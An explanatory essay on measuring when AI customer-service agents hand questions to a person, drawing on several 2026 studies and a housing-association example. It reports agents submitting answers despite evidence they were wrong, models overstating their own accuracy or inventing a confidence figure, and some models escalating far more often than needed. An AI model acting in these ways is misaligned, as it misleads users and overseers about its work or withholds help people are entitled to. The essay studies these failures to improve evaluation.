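If an error costs four times as much as a person's time, the threshold for answering is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. On average, answering costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 times as much as handing over when *p* = 0.7, and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 times as much when *p* = 0.8. The penalty rule for abstention has the same form, and its threshold is also 75% when a wrong answer loses three points.

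Like the penalty, the threshold should vary with the question. If £10 of an officer's time would prevent a transfer plan that costs a tenant £2,000, the agent should hand the question over unless it is at least 99.5% likely to be right.

The formula also holds only if the person is always right. If officers get a share *e* of these questions wrong, the expected cost of handing one over is *c<sub>l</sub>* + *e c<sub>w</sub>*, and the threshold falls to 1 − *e* − *c<sub>l</sub>*/*c<sub>w</sub>*. If *c<sub>w</sub>* is four times *c<sub>l</sub>* and officers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 65%.

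An agent that overestimates its accuracy in effect applies a lower threshold. If it adds ten percentage points to every estimate and uses the correct threshold of 75%, it will answer whenever its real chance of being right is above 65%.

### The thresholds that models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured when eight language models escalate a decision. Each model predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan, and then chose whether to act on each prediction or escalate. Each prompt gave the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for cases of that kind, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

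All the models escalated less often as the stated accuracy rose. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column shows the cost ratio for which that threshold would be correct.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error ÷ cost of a person's time |
|---|---|---|
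| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts that the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Size does not predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model has a higher threshold than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini has a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

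These prompts did not state any costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But a team that switches models could multiply its officers' workload, or sharply increase the number of errors that reach tenants, without changing the instructions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and inferred each model's expected accuracy from how often it then escalated. The inferred accuracy was higher than the model's real accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The models never stated a confidence, so this result assumes that only expected accuracy affected whether they escalated. GPT-5-mini's inferred accuracy averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

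Two changes to the prompt helped, mostly when used together. An error was treated as four times as bad as an escalation, so a decision counted as right if the model escalated when accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

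Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that calculated the expected cost using the accuracy given in the prompt. The model then made almost no mistakes at cost ratios from 2 to 50, even on film recommendations, which were not part of its training.

When the trained model wasn't given the accuracy figure, however, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, only 48 to 68% of its decisions were right. It had learned to do the calculation, but not to estimate its own chance of being right.

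The study is limited as evidence about RAG agents because it involved no document search, and most of its tests gave the model the number that an agent has to estimate from whatever it finds. The housing association could supply a similar number from its own records. Staff could group past answers by question type and by whether the documents supported them, then check a sample from each group for accuracy. If 92% of supported lookups are right but only 55% of supported plans are, the agent can use those figures instead of its own estimate.

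### When a rule requires a person

A confidence threshold does not help with the gas question, because the duty officer has to take over whatever the agent's confidence score. The agent needs the rule that requires this handover, and may have to retrieve it first.

In τ-Banking's simulated bank, Shi and colleagues give the agent two default rules about transfers to a person. The agent may offer a transfer only if it cannot resolve the problem and is sure that no permitted action is left, and it must ask the customer before transferring. If a customer wants a person for something the agent can do, the agent should try to help and may transfer only after the fourth request. Guidance in the bank's documents for specific situations can override both rules.

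A missed document can therefore cause the agent to keep a question it should hand over, or to hand over one it could have answered. Suppose the housing association adopts the same defaults. If the search misses the emergency page, the agent can follow every rule it has read and still respond to the smell of gas by looking for something it can do, perhaps booking an inspection, and offering a transfer only if that fails. It might also transfer a question about a rent balance because the search missed the page explaining how to look one up.

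Agents in that benchmark often missed documents they needed. For a few dangerous situations, the association should put the rule in the agent's permanent instructions, so that the agent has it even when a search fails. Doing this for every rule in a large archive would recreate the crowded prompt that search was meant to avoid.

### Checking whether a handover was due and whether it happened

To score such rules, an evaluator has to answer two questions about each conversation: was a handover warranted, and did the agent make one? Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, turn written policies into small programs that put narrow questions to a language model and combine the answers with ordinary code. One of their tests uses customer-support conversations and a rule that the agent must escalate once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times. The 286 test conversations cover all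 four outcomes almost equally:

| | Agent escalated | Agent did not escalate |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted** | 74 (right) | 69 (wrong) |
| **Not warranted** | 70 (wrong) | 73 (right) |

In one version of the program, the model answers two questions. It reads the whole conversation to determine whether the customer repeated the request often enough, but sees only the agent's last reply when determining whether that reply connected the customer with a person. The code marks the agent right if the two answers match.

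The simpler method is to give a model the whole policy and ask whether the agent handled escalation correctly. GPT-5.4-nano was right 56% of the time with this method, while always answering "yes" would have scored 51%. Programs built by SCOPE raised its accuracy to 82% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 69% to 95%. Some of the gain came from better wording, since rewriting the single question raised Gemini's accuracy to 86%. AFlow, a rival method that also builds programs, did slightly better than SCOPE with the two smaller models that Mazza and Levi tested.

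Separate answers are useful even when they are no more accurate, because a team needs to know which mistake its agent makes. An agent that misses handovers may need better search or a clearer rule, while one that hands over too often may need more permissions.

It can be hard to decide what counts as "warranted", even with a written rule. In one of Mazza and Levi's examples, a customer asks for a refund because a blender has not arrived. The agent suggests checking the tracking page, which shows that someone signed for the parcel. The customer reports this and asks for the refund again, then asks once more after checking with everyone at the address. The reference label is "not warranted" because the news about the signature changed the situation, so the second message doesn't count as a repetition. The program counted three requests, as many customers would.

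"Escalated" also needs a definition. The version of the program described above does not count giving the customer a phone number as escalation. That is reasonable for a refund, but for a gas leak, calling the emergency number may be the fastest way to get help. The association has to decide whether giving the number is enough or whether the agent must also alert the officer.

### When only a person has the missing information

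A rule can specify when the agent should hand a question to a person, but the agent gets no signal when information is missing. It has to notice the gap and recognize that more searching will not fill it.

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries. Annotators took complete tasks and added three to five "blockers" to each, 1,131 in all. About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, a task may ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The answers are not in the files, the database or anything else the agent can search.

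The agent can put questions to a simulated person. If a question targets a blocker, the reply resolves it. Otherwise the reply is only that the question is irrelevant. The main score, Ask-F1, combines two shares with the same formula as token F1:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{all questions asked}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{blockers resolved}}{\text{all blockers}}$$

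An agent that resolves four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Asking about everything scores poorly, and it would also work poorly with a busy housing officer.

In the next table, "full information" is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in three attempts when it had all the details from the start. "Had to ask" is the same share when it had to request the missing details.

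| Model | Task | Full information | Had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% |
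| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% |

The newer GPT-5.5 solved 29% of all tasks when it had to ask, the highest share among the ten models in Trinh and colleagues' fuller results. Its precision and recall were both 53%.

The drop from full information is large partly because of the benchmark's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could rarely solve without asking and could usually solve with all the details. An agent also has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in a single attempt only 14% of the time. The results are good evidence that models miss gaps of this kind, but they do not show how often such gaps occur in ordinary work.

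Many of the gaps appeared only after the agent had started working. When Claude Opus 4.6 could see only the description of a database task, not the database or its documentation, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. A test that puts all the ambiguity in the user's first message would therefore miss many of these gaps.

Agents do not always ask a question when they notice a gap. Trinh and colleagues had a language model sort the agents' failures by cause. In one category, agents pursued the wrong goal or made something up. Claude had 20 such failures on the database tasks while it could ask for help, and in eight of them it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. GPT-5.4 more often acted confidently on a mistaken belief, so it had no reason to ask.

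Training can improve the questions a model asks. The researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for each relevant question, penalised it a third as much for each irrelevant or repeated one, and gave it a final reward based on the share of blockers it had resolved. Its questions and its success rate both improved on 30 new tasks of the same type. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had not just memorised which details database tasks tend to leave out.

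HiL-Bench covers cases where an agent lacks information, but not cases where it lacks the authority to decide. Its simulated person supplies facts and never grants or withholds permission. An agent handling the tenant's request to overlook arrears may have every fact it needs, including the medical letter, and still not be authorized to decide.

### How the cause and timing of a handover affect the result

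A correct decision to escalate can still have a bad result. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied handovers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an AI agent that handled the standard ones.

The agent handled 11,069 chats. An algorithm passed a chat to the worker when a request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer showed frustration or doubt. Workers could also step in on their own. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. The table gives the differences from those matched chats.

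| What happened | Chats | Duration | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm found a request beyond the agent | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Algorithm found a frustrated customer | 954 | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points, possibly chance | −0.52 |
| No handover | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear difference | −0.86 |

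Workers recovered well when the agent handed over a chat because of its technical limits, though this took some extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers. Those handovers tended to come late in the chat, and workers then put in less effort, replying more slowly, sending fewer messages, and doing less to find out what was wrong or offer a solution. They showed about as much empathy as in other handovers.

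Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention is essential. Their data are consistent with this but do not prove it, because the company randomised the workers but not the reason for each handover or its timing. A customer who becomes angry with the agent may have had a harder problem, or less patience, than the customer in the matched chat, and might have given a low rating anyway. A stronger test would randomly vary how much frustration triggers a handover.

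The ratings also measure more than whether the problem was solved. Customers whose chats stayed with the agent came back no more often than those who dealt with a person, but they rated the service 0.86 points lower. If the housing association judged handovers by satisfaction alone, it might send people questions that its agent was answering correctly.

Frustration is also difficult to score automatically. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for handovers by a triage agent for bank customers. Automated and human ratings agreed 76 to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

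### What the person receives

An officer can do little with a ticket that says "gas, urgent" but gives no address. None of the scores so far would reflect this problem, because they measure nothing after the decision to hand over.

Roitman says a handover should contain the original request in the user's own words, what the agent has done and tried, why it stopped, the saved state of the task, and a suggested next step, clearly labelled as a suggestion. The association could score the handover with key-fact recall, the measure it uses for answers. For a gas report, the vital facts might be the address, a phone number, whether anyone feels ill, and what the agent has already told the tenant.

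The whole conversation may not be the best note to send, even though it would give perfect recall. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) tested handovers from a weaker to a stronger AI model partway through programming tasks. When the stronger model received the full history, it recovered less than half of its advantage over the weaker one. With a pair of Claude models, starting from scratch cost less and solved more tasks. People may use a long history differently, but an officer who reads the agent's failed attempts could also adopt its mistaken assumptions. The association could test this by giving some officers the full conversation and others a short note, then comparing how long they take and how often they resolve the problem.

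How the tenant reaches the officer also matters. In a warm transfer, the first worker stays to introduce the customer, while a cold transfer passes the customer straight on. According to the model in *Customer Service Operations* (2026), the better choice depends on the costs, and in some cases also on whether an expert is free or other customers are waiting. A test that records only "transferred" would not distinguish the two.

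### A confusion table with costs

The association can compare agents on the handover decision itself by counting the four outcomes and giving each type of mistake a penalty. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions should go to a person. A needless handover has a penalty of one unit, the value of the officer's time, and a missed handover has a penalty of five. Correct handovers also take up an officer's time, but that time is unavoidable, so the table leaves it out.

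| Outcome | Extra cost each | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted, handed over | 0 | 46 | 35 |
| Warranted, not handed over | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Not warranted, handed over | 1 | 140 | 20 |
| Not warranted, not handed over | 0 | 810 | 930 |
| **Right decisions** | | **85.6%** | **96.5%** |
| **Total extra cost** | | **160** | **95** |

The percentage of right decisions is almost useless here, because an agent that never handed anything over would be right 95% of the time. B is better if a missed handover counts as five units, but A is better if it counts as 20, with a weighted error total of 220 to B's 320. The two agents are level when a missed handover counts about 11 times as much as a needless one.

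Few organisations can measure this ratio precisely, so they should report results for several ratios. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) does this for synthetic hospital workflows, using ratios from 1 to 20. Its main score subtracts five points for a missed handover and one point for a needless handover, but adds one point for each correct decision. A missed handover therefore scores six points less than a correct handover, and a needless handover scores two points less than correctly keeping the task. This makes the effective ratio 3 to 1, lower than the 5 to 1 implied by the penalties alone.

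A single penalty for all missed handovers is too crude for the housing archive. Suppose five of the 50 warranted cases are emergencies and the penalty for missing one is 500 units. If one of B's 15 misses is an emergency and none of A's are, B's total rises from 95 to 590, while A's stays at 160. The association should report missed emergencies separately and refuse to deploy an agent that misses them, however few needless handovers it makes.

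### What a better test would need

Five emergencies are far too few to support that decision. An agent that handles all five correctly could still have a true miss rate of up to 45%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the association would need about 300 emergencies without a miss, many more than it is likely to find in its logs.

Staff can write more test cases, but rewording one case does not create independent evidence. The healthcare benchmark has 400 episodes, 130 of which require escalation, but they all come from 40 underlying scenarios. Its uncertainty is calculated from the 32 scenarios in the test portion, not the 320 episodes. The association would need gas-leak cases that differ in substance, such as a tenant who mentions a headache and a hissing boiler but never uses the word "gas".

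It also needs labels that its own staff agree on. Two officers could independently decide whether each test question warrants a handover, before seeing what the agent did. They should judge by what the agent could have known at the time, so handing over a report of a gas smell is still warranted if the smell turned out to come from the drains. Where officers disagree, the rule may need rewriting before anyone can fairly score an agent on it.

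Tests that combine document search with escalation are still rare. τ-Banking can include both, but a pass rate for whole tasks does not separate wrong handovers from other failures. In HiL-Bench, agents on the database tasks can search business documentation before they ask. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes a task that is closer to the housing archive. A customer has an urgent billing problem that the knowledge base does not resolve. The agent has to identify the customer, search for guidance, open a case that meets the escalation policy, and tell the customer the case number and which team will handle it. The agent passes only if the actions, their order, the reply and the final records are all correct.

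The association could build a small test of this kind from pairs of questions. In one pair, a tenant smells gas now and needs the duty officer, while another smelled it last month, has had the leak repaired, and only wants the date of the next inspection. Staff would run both questions with the normal search, then again with the emergency page placed in the prompt. If the agent refers the first tenant to the officer only when staff supply the page, the search is at fault. If it refers both tenants in both runs, it is probably reacting to the word "gas".
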